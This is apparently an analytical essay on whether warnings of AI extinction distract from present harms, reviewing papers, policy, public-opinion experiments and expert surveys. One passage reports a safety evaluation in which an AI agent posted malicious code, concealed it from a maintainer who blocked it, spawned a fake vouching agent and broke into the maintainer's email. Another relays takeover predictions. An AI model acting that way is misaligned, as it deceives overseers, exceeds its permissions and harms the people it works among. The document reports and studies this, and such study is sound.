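Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument's mechanism in more detail. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for most of this. For instance, the success of ChatGPT explains the surges in both investment and worry, so neither need have caused the other. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute,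 which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

The second premise is a claim about cause and effect that researchers can test. The third depends on how likely extinction is, and someone who thinks it likely will reject the conclusion even if the second premise is true.

### One word for two kinds of danger

Politicians have tried to satisfy both sides. On 1 November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, said that governments must address the full range of AI risks, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Her speech should have satisfied anyone worried only about distraction, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected to it because it put all these risks under the heading of safety.

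Chen, the policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, argues that describing a problem as one of "safety" favours remedies such as technical standards, audits and reporting requirements. These can correct a system that malfunctions, but they do little about software that watches workers every minute of the day exactly as their employer intended. Campaigners who accept safety as the common goal may be able to question only how well a company runs such a system, not whether it should run it.

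He takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from "lawless violence", meaning violence by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, that wording made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy instead of reducing the violence.

Chen's argument could be right even if present harms dominated public debate, so counting headlines can't test it. A test would have to compare the remedies that legislators adopt. The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample, because it sorts uses of AI by risk and still bans some outright. Chen also doesn't show that President Biden's executive order, which addressed work and housing under the title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI", would have given workers more under another title.

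Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can share without agreeing on what it means. He compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A recruitment program that marks down women would fail the Blueprint's standard but pass SB 1047's, while a model that treated every applicant fairly but helped somebody make a pathogen could pass the Blueprint's and fail SB 1047's.

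The vagueness is useful because it lets groups with different worries support the same order. Wang worries that it also hides choices. For example, restricting China's access to advanced chips can pass for a safety measure, although worse relations with China might increase the danger of catastrophe as much as reduce it.

At the British summit in 2023, Harris asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes this to mean "safety for whom?" Harris's remark works better as a question about who gets to set priorities than as a definition of "existential", which would then cover any ruined life and be useless for picking out threats to everyone. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the question to poorer countries and argues that neither the talk of doom nor the usual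 list of immediate harms describes their situation well. Its example is Kenya, which had online misinformation wars before large language models existed.

### Harms that nobody can document in advance

Paul Christiano made the opposite case prominently in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die.

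Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his figure for the shorter period. If both figures describe the same course of events, the chance of a takeover in the second or third year, given none in the first, would be

1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.44

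so most of the danger he sees is more than a year away. These are one expert's judgements, and no record of past takeovers exists to check them against.

His host, Geoffrey Hinton, said the underlying reason for worry is that a system can be intelligent without wanting what people want, and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano added a case from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

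That incident is documented, so it meets the critics' own standard of evidence. It shows that a model deceived people to finish a task. The claim that a future model could deceive a government, and keep doing so, is still a prediction.

The argument for acting on predictions of this kind has its own premises:

1. Some harms would be so large, or so hard to reverse, that people have to prevent them because they could not repair them.
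2. Nobody can document such a harm before it happens.
3. A rule that admits only documented harms therefore excludes these harms, however likely they are.
4. The worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Therefore governments should sometimes act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

The fourth premise is the subject of Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial. Price, a philosopher, recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. For AI he suggests the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to

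8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800

expected deaths, which most governments would take some trouble to avoid.

Price's comparison has the same problem with units as deaths per ton of coal. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight is in AI. If it is the release of a new model, and companies release 100 a year, the limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year. If it is a year of AI development, the limit is a hundred times stricter.

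A familiar objection is that people could block almost any activity by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities people quote for an AI disaster are far from tiny, a reply that depends on how reliable those probabilities are. He argues more convincingly that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading researchers' warnings as fearmongering.

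In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a related complaint about officials who hold any regulation to a high standard of evidence. They compare this with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. These precedents support people concerned with present harms at least as well as those concerned with catastrophe, because a company that denies its hiring software is biased can also ask for more evidence. The paper proposes that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks, which could suit both camps because an inspector with access to a model can look for bias as well as deception.

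*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. But accepting prediction as evidence doesn't settle how much of it a legislator needs before acting. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

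### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best test of the distraction premise so far is a study of the public, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, about 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked participants in the first experiment how capable AI was of causing various harms, those in the second how likely the harms were and how much they would matter, and those in the third all three questions.

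The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. These were the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
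| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They adjusted their p-values for this reason.

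Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this finding. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so if the headlines reduced concern there, they probably did so by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

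In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to press for regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. They argued that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If they are right, talk of extinction has been losing the competition for public attention, and campaigners who fear extinction may do better to talk about immediate harms.

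These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of coverage. Participants can also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

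### Money, research and laws

Evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive grants after warnings of extinction became prominent in spring 2023. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. This rules out a sudden collapse in funding, but the group might have received still more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and one funder is a small sample.

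In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, 2,874 only safety terms and 609 both. Ethics research evidently continued at these conferences, though two of the 12 specialise in it, and the count leaves out preprints and most of companies' private work.

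Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, and they describe the divide as a schism. That word seems too strong, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers in their data had a record that mixed safety and ethics terms. Separation is also different from distraction, since two groups can ignore each other for years without either taking funding from the other.

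On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, whose governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophe. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which addresses catastrophe. California therefore passed both kinds of law within about a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one crowds out the other.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the second *International AI Safety Report* both dropped bias as a topic and kept the extreme dangers. If the distraction argument is right, this is roughly what one would expect of institutions with limited staff or pages. But governments can have reasons to drop bias that are unrelated to extinction. The White House had such reasons when it told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its framework.

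To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare several years of spending on present harms by funders or agencies that took up existential risk with spending by similar ones that did not.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some philosophers think the risks that concern the two camps could both lead to existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent machine suddenly overpowers humanity, the "decisive" hypothesis. Her alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

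She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars, although no single system set out to destroy humanity.

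*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that AI's present harms could make other existential risks worse.

One objection to the hypothesis is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but those economies recovered, so it is poor evidence for irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and calls for computer simulations to develop the idea, but nobody has observed the decisive route either.

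If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on misinformation or surveillance is also work against extinction, and a person who fears extinction has a reason to fund it. But this doesn't cover everything the critics care about. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. A woman denied a loan by a biased program has been wronged even if civilisation never collapses, and a funder who counted only harms that contribute to collapse might give her case no weight.

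The two routes also call for different institutions. For the decisive route, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For the accumulative route, she proposes many separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole banking system. She wants governments to build both, and she asks researchers to give "equal attention" to the way social harms compound. Someone who shares Christiano's view of the next three years would reject an equal split, because a takeover in 2029 would come long before the slow decline Kasirzadeh describes was complete. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away would also reject it, because they would consider half the money too much to spend on that risk.

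In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) address the division by examining what "AI safety" covers. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on a blurred image, and only a few papers discussed extinction. They conclude that AI safety continues the engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that people can belong to the field without accepting any prediction of doom.

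Their method partly determined this result. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noisy data. A search for "fair" or "bias" would have made the field look more like AI ethics. They acknowledge leaving out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that engineers were doing much unglamorous safety work by then. It can't establish what the term should mean, because counting the papers required choosing a meaning first.

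### Which danger comes first

Even if a broader definition settles who belongs to the field of AI safety, funders must still choose which work to support. Price thinks scarce money is a reason for specialists to work together, since they waste effort when they ignore each other. That works when one measure addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks, as when techniques for explaining a model's decisions help expose both prejudice and deception. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures don't address both. Removing biased text from training data, for example, might do nothing to stop a model from escaping human control.

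Experts disagree about which AI risks are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of respondents, ahead of the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a common set of facts, tied at 21.6%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

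These answers don't divide neatly into present harms and future catastrophes, and nearly three-quarters of the experts didn't choose even the top-ranked risk. The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided the risks. Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are closely related. If the researchers had combined them, between 22% and 44% of the experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many chose both. That could have put it well ahead of weapons.
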